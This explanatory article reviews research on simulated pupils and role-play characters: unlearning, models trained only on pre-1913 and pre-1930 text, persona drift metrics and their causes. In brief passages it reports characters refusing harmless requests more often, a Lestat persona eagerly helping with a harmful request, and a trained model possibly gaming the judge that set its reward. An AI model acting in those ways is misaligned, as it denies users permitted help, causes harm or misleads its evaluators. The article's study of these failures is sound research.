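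The researchers collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 topics and picked the 16 most common topics for unlearning. For each question in the unlearning set, they trained the model towards three plausible wrong answers instead of the right one. They used other questions to help preserve the knowledge the model was meant to keep. They varied the size of the unlearning set from 10% to 50% of the questions on the chosen topics, and tested the model on different questions about the same topics.

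The original model got about 85% of the test questions right. Accuracy fell to about 75% after unlearning on 10% of the training questions, and to below 50% after unlearning on 40% or more. Since the test questions were new to the model, it hadn't just memorised which answers to avoid. But a simulated student needs to lack some knowledge and keep the rest, and all the test questions came from the 16 topics chosen for unlearning, so the test doesn't show whether the model still knew the other six.

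Song and colleagues then tried two ways of reteaching the model. The first was to retrain it on the correct answers to the questions it had unlearned. In the second, the model answered a question and explained its choice, another model judged the answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as a coach, explained what was wrong. They then used the conversation to train the model a little further and had it answer the question again.

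Both methods restored only some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap was larger after heavier unlearning. On exception handling, the model with 10% unlearning began to improve within the first few rounds of coaching. The models with 30% and 50% unlearning got only occasional answers right for a long time.

This is an advantage for learning by teaching. A prompted student already knows the answer and can correct itself at any moment, but this student improves when its parameters change. However, the coach always knew the right answer, and Song and colleagues didn't test how the student would respond to a wrong explanation. AlgoBo, the simulated student that beginners taught to program, failed in that situation.

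### Whether the knowledge is gone

The model literally still has its knowledge of Python, because Song and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones to adjust the model's output. Removing the extra parameters would restore the original model.

Someone teaching the simulated student needs to know whether the knowledge can come out while the extra parameters are in place. The partial recovery doesn't settle this. If the model had only learned to hide the right answers, one might expect a little retraining to bring nearly all of them back, and it didn't. But a model that had never seen Python probably wouldn't have reached the same accuracy from a few hundred multiple-choice questions. A more informative test would give the same lessons to a model that never learned the material and compare how fast the two learn,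 but Song and colleagues didn't have such a model.

All of the questions in the study were multiple-choice, so other kinds of question would also help. A model trained to prefer wrong options in a multiple-choice test may still be able to write correct code, just as a Beethoven character confused about quick sort may not be confused by a question that never mentions Python.

### Wrong answers in an expert's words

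Song and colleagues show how the student answered one question before and after teaching. The question was why a programmer would write `raise NewError('msg') from original_error`, which links a new error to the one that caused it. Before teaching, the student chose the answer that this hides the original error. It explained that hiding the message stops attackers from reading sensitive information in the stack trace, the list of steps that led to the error.

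The answer is wrong, but unlike a novice's. Detailed error messages can help attackers, and a beginner who doesn't know what the line of code does is unlikely to know that. The student has lost one fact but still has an experienced programmer's vocabulary and background knowledge. Prompted pupils who explained a childish mistake in textbook language had the same problem.

The training also pushes the model towards several wrong answers for each question rather than towards a particular misconception, so its errors may be closer to those of Carl, who makes mistakes anywhere, than to Ana's. Song and colleagues see a progression from partial misconceptions to persistent ones as unlearning increases, but they don't report whether a student who makes a mistake on one question makes the matching mistake on the next.

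It is also unclear whether unlearning beats a good prompt. Song and colleagues claim in their abstract that unlearning produced more novice-like answers than prompts alone, but they report no results for a prompted student and list that comparison as future work. DeepSeek, a much stronger model, also rewrote the student's replies to improve their grammar and tone, so some of what sounded like a student in the conversations came from DeepSeek.

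### Models that stop in 1913 and 1930

The surest way to keep a model from knowing something is to leave it out of the training data. Several groups have trained language models only on old text, so the models' knowledge ends at a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) explains that the text stops at the end of 1930 because that is the cutoff for the public domain in the United States.

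Prompts that tell a model to ignore everything after a cutoff date tend to fail on questions that depend on a later event without mentioning it, such as the planned year of the Tokyo Olympics. A model that was never trained on text about the event can't make that mistake, so nobody has to anticipate the question.

### Testing for knowledge of the future

Luo and colleagues tested this with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated 1700 to 2025. They first measured how well each model predicted a short description of the event and its year, in bits per byte. A higher score means the model gave the text a lower probability. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie showed a similar rise around its own cutoff, while a modern Llama model showed none at either date.

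Surprise is only indirect evidence of what a model knows. A description of a moon landing might surprise an old model because of its vocabulary, even if the model had learned about the event from a stray document. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly whether they knew about 1,744 of the events. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, and the lenient one required only the detail. GPT-1900, in the last row, is a smaller model with a cutoff of 1900.

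| Model | Known events, strict | Known events, lenient | Future events, strict | Future events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The leaks in the table are very rare, but a low leak rate is weaker evidence of a clean boundary when a model recalls little of what it has read, because it would also fail to recall most of what leaked in. The version of TypewriterLM with more tuning gave a correct detail for only a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, a leak rate of 0.6% means that about 3% of the later events were in its training text. Talkie's result is stronger evidence because Talkie knows much more about events before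 its cutoff.

### How the future got in

One cause was that the library catalogue dates a journal or series by the year it began, so later volumes can pass a filter for old books. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which has run since 1789.

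Old books can also contain new text, such as a modern editor's introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronisms, but an early version of Talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The released version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI systems, which transcribe scans of old print more accurately than older software does, sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

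The model must then learn to hold a conversation, usually from modern examples. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period, and one early version spoke in bulleted lists after training.

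Luo and colleagues were stricter. In nearly all of their training examples, the model's reply could use only words from a single old passage, plus common function words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for modern knowledge. A version of TypewriterLM then learned to write the questions for the rest. But a modern model still chose which examples to keep, and Luo and colleagues point out that their tests wouldn't detect modern social values. A model trained this way could therefore have picked up a 2026 assistant's manners even if it knew nothing about the world after 1913.

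The boundary also has to hold once the model is part of a larger system. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that later information can enter through the prompt, a search tool or a safety filter, and recommend testing the complete system.

### What the old models can't do

There is far less old text than modern text, and much of the old text is badly scanned. The table shows scores on two standard tests, taken before any tuning for conversation. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

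| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie is roughly as good as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. The tests exaggerate how far models trained on old text lag behind modern ones, because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Levine and colleagues trained a model on modern text with the same design as Talkie and the same amount of computing. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference between the two models.

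Scanning errors account for some of the rest. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

These limits affect what a character can do in conversation. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 to see whether encountering a 1930 outlook would change how they saw the past. Because Talkie has more trouble than GPT-5.5 staying coherent in long conversations, they used a guessing game in which people predicted how the model would complete sentences on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. The researchers had sampled the model's answers in advance and kept the coherent ones.

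People who used Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The rating hardly changed among those who used GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 answered as a modern AI, so the study can't show whether a modern model told to play someone from 1930 would have lowered the rating as much.

### A date is not a person

Training on old text works because books have dates, but no similar label shows which texts a particular pupil could have learned from. To build Raphael this way, a developer would need billions of words that never show anyone borrowing in subtraction, directly or by implication, but still teach everything else a third-grader knows. Old books wouldn't help, since arithmetic textbooks taught borrowing long before 1913. A pupil with a different misconception would need another collection and another model. Raphael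 is also supposed to learn to borrow eventually, perhaps in the middle of a conversation.

Even for historical characters, limiting the training data to a period doesn't limit the model to what a particular person knew. TypewriterLM was trained on law reports, parliamentary debates and the papers of the Royal Society. If it plays a farm labourer in 1913, it won't mention the First World War, but it may well show more knowledge of chemistry than a labourer would have had. If it played Beethoven, who died in 1827, it would have to avoid mentioning 86 years of later history. Yakura and colleagues caution that such a model is neither a historical person nor proof of what people then believed, because it reflects only what libraries happened to keep.

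The farm labourer therefore still needs a written knowledge state, as Raphael does. The record is shorter with the old model because it doesn't have to list everything that happened after 1913.

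## What persona drift is and how it is measured

Persona drift is a trend away from the assigned persona over a conversation, without a cause inside the role. A single bad reply doesn't show it. If Raphael borrows correctly at turn ten and goes back to subtracting the smaller digit from the larger at turn eleven, the model has leaked once.

Drift means that departures from a persona become more frequent or larger as the conversation gets longer, so a steady rate of leaks isn't drift either. Neil, the simulated pupil with the fraction misconception, departed from his profile in about one reply in fifteen. If that rate holds throughout a conversation, a departure is no more likely at turn ten than at turn one.

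Characters can also change for reasons inside the role. Raphael may learn something from his teacher, or get fed up after four wrong answers and start replying in single words. This mood affects how he talks but not what he knows, and it should pass when things improve. If he has become cheerful and articulate by turn thirty and nothing in the conversation explains it, he has drifted.

### The right answer at turn ten

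Suppose Raphael is asked for 182 − 125 twice, and answers 63 at turn one and 57, which is correct, at turn ten. The rest of the transcript gives some idea of why the answer changed.

| Evidence | Suggests learning | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| What the teacher said before turn ten | Explained why he can't swap the digits | Only praised him, or talked about something else |
| How he explains 57 | Uses the teacher's words or drawing, perhaps with a gap | Gives a textbook account that nobody gave him |
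| His answer to 403 − 127, which means borrowing across a zero | Gets stuck, because nobody has covered this | Solves it |
| The rest of his behaviour | Same vocabulary, same gaps elsewhere | Longer sentences, and other gaps closing too |

Raphael's profile complicates this, because directions for borrowing help him with only one problem. If the teacher gives directions at turn nine, an answer of 57 at turn ten and another swapped-digit answer at turn eleven would both be faithful to the profile. If he borrowed correctly from then on, he would seem to have learned, but he would have broken his profile. Telling learning from drift requires a description of how the character is supposed to change.

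Even with a good profile, one transcript can mislead. The teacher may have explained borrowing just before a change that would have happened anyway. A developer could check by copying the conversation many times and changing only the teacher's last remark, at an early turn and a late one, with no teaching about borrowing in between. These are invented results for 100 copies of each kind:

| Teacher's last remark | Answers of 57 at turn two | Answers of 57 at turn ten |
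|---|---|---|
| Explains why he can't swap the digits | 80 | 85 |
| Says something irrelevant | 10 | 75 |

At turn two, this Raphael needs the explanation to answer correctly. By turn ten he hardly needs it, so he has drifted. If the irrelevant remark had also produced 75 correct answers at turn two, the model would never have held the misconception. The Selective Flip Score compares kinds of feedback in a similar way, but it does not compare early turns with late ones.

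### Checking every line

Some researchers look for drift in a model's internal activity, but most measures use only text. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three text-based measures. The researchers had small open models play a chat partner, a student and a therapy patient, each talking to another model. Llama-3.1-70B then judged the conversations.

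- Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the character's lines with the persona. The judge gives 1 to a line that fits and 0 to one that contradicts it, and the score is the average over all T lines.
- Line-to-line consistency compares each line after the first with everything the character said earlier. A line gets 1 only if it contradicts none of the earlier lines, and the score is the average over T − 1 lines.
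- Q&A consistency uses five multiple-choice questions that the judge writes from the persona. The character answers them at each turn, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona.

Suppose Raphael answers five subtraction problems, one per line. He uses his own method in the first three lines and borrows correctly in the last two, although nobody has taught him how. His prompt-to-line score is 3/5, or 0.6. Of the four lines after the first, only lines two and three agree with what came before, so his line-to-line score is 2/4, or 0.5. If he answers 24 of the 25 questions about his persona correctly, his Q&A score is 0.96.

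Raphael's scores would be the same if, between the third and fourth lines, a teacher had taught him to borrow. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may penalise justified changes. The patients in their framework are supposed to keep showing symptoms however well the therapist does, so a patient who slowly improved for good reasons would lose points. An average also hides the order of the lines. Raphael would still get 0.6 for prompt-to-line if the two bad lines came first and he then settled into the role, which is the opposite of drift. To see drift, a researcher has to plot the scores by turn.

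In the prompt-to-line test, the judge is given each line on its own, without the question it answers, so it can miss lines that continue a false story. In one published example, the persona is Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery. In the dialogue, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge flags this and a story about a cliff rescue, but it passes three more lines about the invented job because, on their own, they sound like an outdoorsy man who cares about his community.

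The Q&A test has a different weakness, which is that its prompt includes the persona as well as the conversation, so the model can look up the answers. It may therefore pass the test even if it behaves quite differently in the conversation, much as the model playing Shakespeare could deny knowing Beth Harmon and then answer a question about her.

### Consistent because it repeats itself

Line-to-line consistency can rise while a character drifts. In longer conversations, Mistral's and Llama's prompt-to-line scores gradually fell while their line-to-line scores rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that don't fit the persona generally fit each other. But a character who fit his persona at first and drifted halfway through would contradict his early lines, and the line-to-line formula counts every such conflict. So these characters may have drifted almost immediately, as Ethan did,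 or the judge may have missed conflicts with much earlier lines.

Repetition helps with both scores. In one example, Deborah, who lives in West Virginia, copies her partner's sentence about loving the parks around Duluth, the partner's area, and ends the conversation by saying it three times with almost no changes. The judge marks all three lines as false to her persona, but they don't contradict each other.

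A character can get a perfect prompt-to-line score while repeating itself. Anaís, a social work student who likes cooking, scores 1.0 even though she tells a chef five times in five lines that food connects people. Nothing she says contradicts her persona, but no real person would talk like that. Abdulhai and colleagues also noticed that Llama's conversations were much more varied than Mistral's, and they think this is why Llama scored lower. A developer who picks the model with the highest score may therefore be picking the least varied one.

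### Using the score as a reward

Abdulhai and colleagues then compared three methods of training Llama-3.1-8B to raise its prompt-to-line score. First, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate lines from the earlier conversations. They then trained the fine-tuned model further in two separate ways. One was KTO, which uses lines labelled as good or bad. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, with the judge's score for each line as the reward.

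| Training | Open conversation | Student | Therapy patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

PPO raised the scores by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. The abstract says inconsistency fell by over 55%, which understates the reduction. The average share of lines that the judge marked as inconsistent fell by 95% in open conversation, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient.

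In open conversation, nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. The imitated lines included some from Mistral, which had scored 0.955 without any training, so Llama may have just learned to talk more like Mistral. Reinforcement learning helped more with the student and patient roles.

Training with PPO also slowed the patient's decline. The untrained patient scored 0.738 in conversations of 10 lines and 0.571 in conversations of 60. After PPO, it scored 0.953 and 0.877. Among the untrained roles in this comparison, only the patient got worse in longer conversations. The student's score barely changed, and the chat partner's rose from 0.488 to 0.714.

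The main doubt is whether the characters improved or only learned to score well with the judge that supplied both the rewards and the final scores. After training, a different model rated ten conversations per task and gave the patients only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. Those scores would fit a patient who repeats the same symptoms whatever the therapist says, but there are no ratings of the untrained patient for comparison.

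The student results also have little to do with knowledge. Each of the 27 student personas has a school level and a preferred way of learning, such as through stories or solving problems, but none lists anything the student gets wrong. A score of 0.994 means that the student kept asking for stories, which a model could do while knowing far more than any pupil.

### Asking the same questions again

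Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift by interviewing the character repeatedly. Before the conversation starts, they ask the character which values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it at this stage of life. They ask the same questions at set points during the conversation. Each interview is a separate call to the model with a copy of the history, so the questions and answers never enter the conversation.

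A program then turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Luo and Laban define drift at turn t as:

drift = 1 − cosine(first answer, answer at turn t)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the embedding of the first answer is (1, 0) and the embedding of the answer at turn fifteen is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the drift is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the embedding at turn twenty is (0.6, 0.8), the drift is 0.4.

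Plotting these values by turn gives a drift curve. The area under the curve sums up a whole conversation in one number. Here are two invented characters, with interviews every five turns:

| Turn | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First character | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second character | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The area under the curve between two interviews is the average of their two values times the five turns between them. For the first character, the areas are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, for a total of 2.0. For the second, they are 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, which is also 2.0. The first character is still getting further from the persona, while the second moved away and then returned to it. So the area is useful for comparing methods over many conversations, but only the curve shows whether a character is drifting.

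### What the distance leaves out

Each later answer is compared with the first, so a character who is wrong from the start and stays wrong shows no drift. The distance also depends on the topic of conversation, not only on the character. Someone who has spent twenty turns discussing a pension may mention retirement when asked about motivation, and the embedding will move even though the character has not changed. Luo and Laban assume that their questions are independent of the topic, but the first one asks what guides the character's decisions "in this situation", which encourages the character to bring up the topic.

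The opposite problem could be worse for a simulated pupil, because Raphael could lose his misconception with little change in the measure. "I did 5 minus 2 and got 63" and "I did 12 minus 5 and got 57" are worded so similarly that their embeddings may be close together, although only the first shows the misconception.

Luo and Laban used the measure to test a remedy. When two models talk to each other, each normally gets the transcript with standard role labels, which may not match its own point of view. Luo and Laban relabelled every line as SELF or PARTNER from the point of view of the model about to speak. They tried this with three models and 50 personas of people seeking advice, in conversations of up to 20 messages.

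The new labels reduced average drift on all three questions, by between 0.006 and 0.042. The smallest change, in DeepSeek's answers about motivation, could easily be due to chance. The largest, in GPT-4o-mini's answers about coping with stress, was fairly big compared with the variation between conversations. But without a figure for how far an embedding moves when a character only rewords an answer, it is hard to tell whether anyone would notice a change of 0.042.

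The clearest result comes from human readers rather than embeddings. They checked the conversations for echoing, where one character takes over the other's role or point of view, as Deborah did. They found it in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels.

### Testing a hundred turns without writing them every time

Measuring a character after 100 turns takes a lot of computation if every test question needs its own long conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this by generating one long conversation and cutting it at ten evenly spaced points, from the beginning to the end. For a conversation of 102 rounds, the cuts come after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. They then added each test question to the end of each of the ten partial conversations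 and collected the replies.

One of their tests has 450 questions. This method requires 102 replies to make the conversation and 4,500 to run the test at all ten lengths. Giving every question its own conversation of 102 rounds would take 45,900 replies and test only one length. The method also keeps each question out of the history for the next.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models from four families, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each model also held the same conversations without a persona, as a baseline. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions. The others used real requests that people had made to AI systems, such as planning a trip to Lyon or finding a shortbread recipe. The researchers ran every conversation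 twice, with the questions in a different order. Even the longest conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows, so a lack of room did not cause any loss of persona.

| What they measured | Over an interview | Over a series of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Fell | Fell further |
| Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise | Got worse | Got worse by a similar amount |
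| Answers to general instructions | Improved towards the baseline | Improved, then got worse |
| Following precise rules about form | No clear trend | Declined, though mostly within the margin of error |
| Refusing harmful requests | More often | More often |
| Refusing harmless requests | More often | No increase |

At the start, the characters were more likely than the baseline both to help with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. When first asked how to cause someone pain, the model playing Lestat answered with relish. After 102 rounds, it refused. A developer who looked only at the safety results would mistake the partial loss of the characters for an improvement.

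The characters' personality scores moved away from the correct values and towards those of the baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for groups of words that distinguished a character's replies from the baseline's, such as "Gaston" together with "fights". By the last round, there were 41% fewer of these groups. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

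The characters turned back into the ordinary assistant rather than becoming random. For Raphael, this would be the worst direction to drift in, because the ordinary assistant can borrow. None of the eight characters was a pupil, though, and the knowledge test checked whether a character got its own background right. It wasn't designed to catch a character who knew too much.

They also conclude that there is a trade-off between playing a persona and following instructions. Part of this trade-off comes from the test itself. One general instruction is to convert a decimal number to binary, and the grading rules put accuracy ahead of character. Gaston, a boastful hunter, should do this badly, so a model that plays him faithfully loses points and regains them as it drifts out of character.

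Some of the users' requests, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", may also have sped up the drift because they address the model as an assistant. Users might realistically ask these questions of an assistant with a funny voice, but a teacher talking to Raphael would have no reason to. The steeper decline with requests may therefore not occur in a lesson.

### What a character reports and what it does

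Measures based on interviewing a character depend on the assumption that its answers reflect its behaviour. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, a study of simulated students with ADHD. Five models played students whose prompts described frequent, moderate or few symptoms, such as losing focus, forgetting things or interrupting.

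Each student talked with a friend about the school day for nine turns. After turns three, six and nine, the student filled in a questionnaire about its own symptoms, again in a separate copy of the conversation. Three of the same five models also acted as observers, reading the last three turns in separate calls without the persona and rating the symptoms they saw. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

In the unscripted conversations, the friend was a model that asked open follow-up questions. In the scripted ones, the student answered fixed questions about listening in class, working in a group and keeping up with homework. The table shows how much the scores changed between the first and last checks.

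| Symptoms in the persona | Conversation | Student's own report | Observers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Unscripted | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| Frequent | Scripted | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Moderate | Unscripted | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Moderate | Scripted | +1.2 | −0.1 |

In unscripted conversations, the students kept describing themselves as they had at the start, while observers saw less and less of the symptoms. Teachers would notice the decline because they see only the behaviour, but an interview like the one in *SPASM* could have failed to detect it at all.

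A separate experiment in the same study gives another reason to distrust the questionnaires. When the prompt said only "You are a student", the models reported about as many symptoms as students with moderate ADHD (18.2 points versus 18.0). Observers who read the models' accounts of a school day scored the models at 4.4.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the ratings may have fallen because the friends moved on to subjects where inattention doesn't show, rather than because the persona had faded. The scripted conversations seem to favour this explanation, since the symptoms were as visible in the last three turns as in the first three. But the scripted questions could also have worked as reminders of the persona, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

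The same problem would come up with Raphael. If the teacher spends the last ten turns asking how he feels about maths, there will be no wrong answers to count, and a rating of his mistakes will fall. Measuring drift requires giving the character the same chance to make the mistake early and late in the conversation.

The study also measures only stability. A real student with ADHD may be distracted in one lesson and absorbed in the next, so a perfectly even score could be unrealistic. A chat with a friend also puts much less pressure on a persona than a lesson, where a teacher is trying to change what the student thinks.

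### How far to trust the judges

Language models did most of the scoring in all these studies, and their mistakes can be basic. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, the persona is a college student who likes to connect ideas across subjects, and the student does so in a lesson on Zeus. The judge had to answer YES if a line contradicted the persona. On three of the five lines, it explained that the line fitted the persona and then answered YES. The student scored 0.4, but the judge's explanations supported a score of 1.0. In a lesson on Napoleon, the judge described several of the student's lines as contradicting the persona but still gave the student 1.0. Errors like these also went into the rewards during training.

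Abdulhai and colleagues measured how well people agreed with the judge and with one another using kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Their tables give averages of 0.552 between people and the judge and 0.303 among people, but their text gives 0.400 and 0.063. In both sets, people agreed with the judge more than with one another. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is reliable, but it could also mean that "consistent with the persona" is too vague a standard for anyone to apply.

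Results from Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a judge's agreement with a human rater depends heavily on what is being judged. One of the researchers rated 250 items that their judge had also rated. Kappa was 0.96 for whether a reply was a refusal, 0.44 for which of two replies better fitted a character, and only 0.12 for which better followed a general instruction, partly because both replies were often equally good. For knowledge, style and staying in character, each scored from 1 to 5, the judge and the researcher gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. That is good enough to show a clear trend over many conversations, as long as the judge's errors don't change with conversation length, but not to decide whether a particular reply broke character.

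A larger share of the judge's flags will also be false when the failure is rare. In Luo and Laban's study, echoing was common with the standard labels, and human readers confirmed it in 97% of the conversations that the judge flagged. With the new labels, the judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations, but the human readers found no echoing in any of them. Because a better method makes the failure rarer, a developer who relies on the judge alone will underestimate the improvement.

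*PersonaEval* (2025) tests whether models used to judge role-play can tell from a dialogue which character is speaking. A model that can't do this is unlikely to be able to judge whether a character is well played. People identified the speaker correctly 90.8% of the time, more often than the models did. Better reasoning improved the models' accuracy, but training them specifically on role-play did not. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may well be smaller now.

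*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) found that LLM judges do better with narrower questions. On the study's hard set of personality examples, where guessing scores 0.5, a Llama judge scored 0.58 with a single overall question. With structured questions about things like the character's stance or style, it scored between 0.71 and 0.76. A Qwen judge rose from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79.

The best evidence for automated judges comes from *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of memory in role-playing systems. On 200 sampled queries, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. So on at least some kinds of role-play, a strong recent model can agree with a human rater almost as closely as a second human does. In the ADHD study, the models' ratings were also very close to those of five psychologists, but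 the psychologists read only 20 single accounts of a working day. Nobody checked the models' ratings of the conversations, where the drift appeared, and the three models agreed with each other less on the unscripted conversations than on the scripted ones.

A developer testing a simulated pupil can avoid some of these problems. A program could give Raphael the same five subtraction problems every few turns, in a separate copy of the conversation, and compare his answers with the ones his rule produces. The program could tell 63 from 57 without a judge, and it would catch a change that an embedding might miss. Someone would still have to read his explanations to check that they sound like a third-grader's.

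## Why characters drift and what slows it

Persona drift has three main explanations: the opening instruction may lose influence as the conversation grows, the model may return to its trained assistant manner, or it may take on its partner's manner. If the instruction is losing influence, the character should drift in any long conversation and recover when someone repeats the instruction. A model returning to its assistant manner should end up behaving much the same whoever it talks to, while a model taking on its partner's manner should behave differently with each partner. These last two are hard to tell apart in a lesson, because Raphael's partner is a teacher who, like the assistant, can borrow in subtraction and explains things clearly.

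### The fading instruction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave two copies of a chatbot different instructions and let them talk for eight rounds. For example, one copy might be told to sound joyful and the other to reply only in French. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had a program check whether the second copy answered in French.

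Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's replies.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention caused the drift. When a model produces a word, it gives every earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, a 100-token instruction would get 10% of the total after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000. In LLaMA2-7B, however, the instruction's share stayed level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply after each message from its conversation partner.

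Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the instruction's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1 and shrinks the other weights to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2, and the rest falls from 0.96 to 0.8. For the same loss of general knowledge, split-softmax kept the model to its instruction at least as well as repeating the instruction did, though repetition did better late in the conversation and split-softmax did better early.

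This doesn't show that falling attention causes drift. Li and colleagues themselves say that they saw the two happen together. Making an instruction more prominent would probably help the model follow it, whatever had weakened its effect.

Later work confirms that characters drift. But when Luz de Araujo and colleagues accounted for differences in length, characters still drifted faster over a series of requests than over an interview. So the number of words between the instruction and the reply can't fully explain the drift.

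### Do larger models drift more?

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* that larger models drift more. They had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, and gave them psychological questionnaires after every 12 themes. The smallest Llama 3.1 model showed no significant change in 23 of the 40 traits measured, compared with 6 for the middle model and 7 for the largest.

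But none of the models in this comparison had a persona. The small ones often declined to discuss their lives, saying they were AIs, and that answer varies little. The large ones invented memories and feelings, which Choi and colleagues think influenced their later answers. When the researchers gave the largest Llama a persona, the number of stable traits rose from 7 to 10 or 16, depending on the kind of persona. For GPT-4o, the number fell from 5 to 2 with one kind and rose to 6 with the other.

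In contrast to the 2024 result, later evidence from Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggests that larger models lose less of an assigned persona. The 2024 result is better read as a warning about models that make up a character as they go.

### Finding the assistant inside the model

The same study of long conversations found that fading characters became more like the ordinary assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that assistant in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and worked as follows:

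1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. Another model judged how fully each answer played the role, and they discarded the failures.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers per role, called a role vector.
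4. They did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as its ordinary self.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully in-character role vectors from the ordinary-self average. The result is the Assistant Axis.

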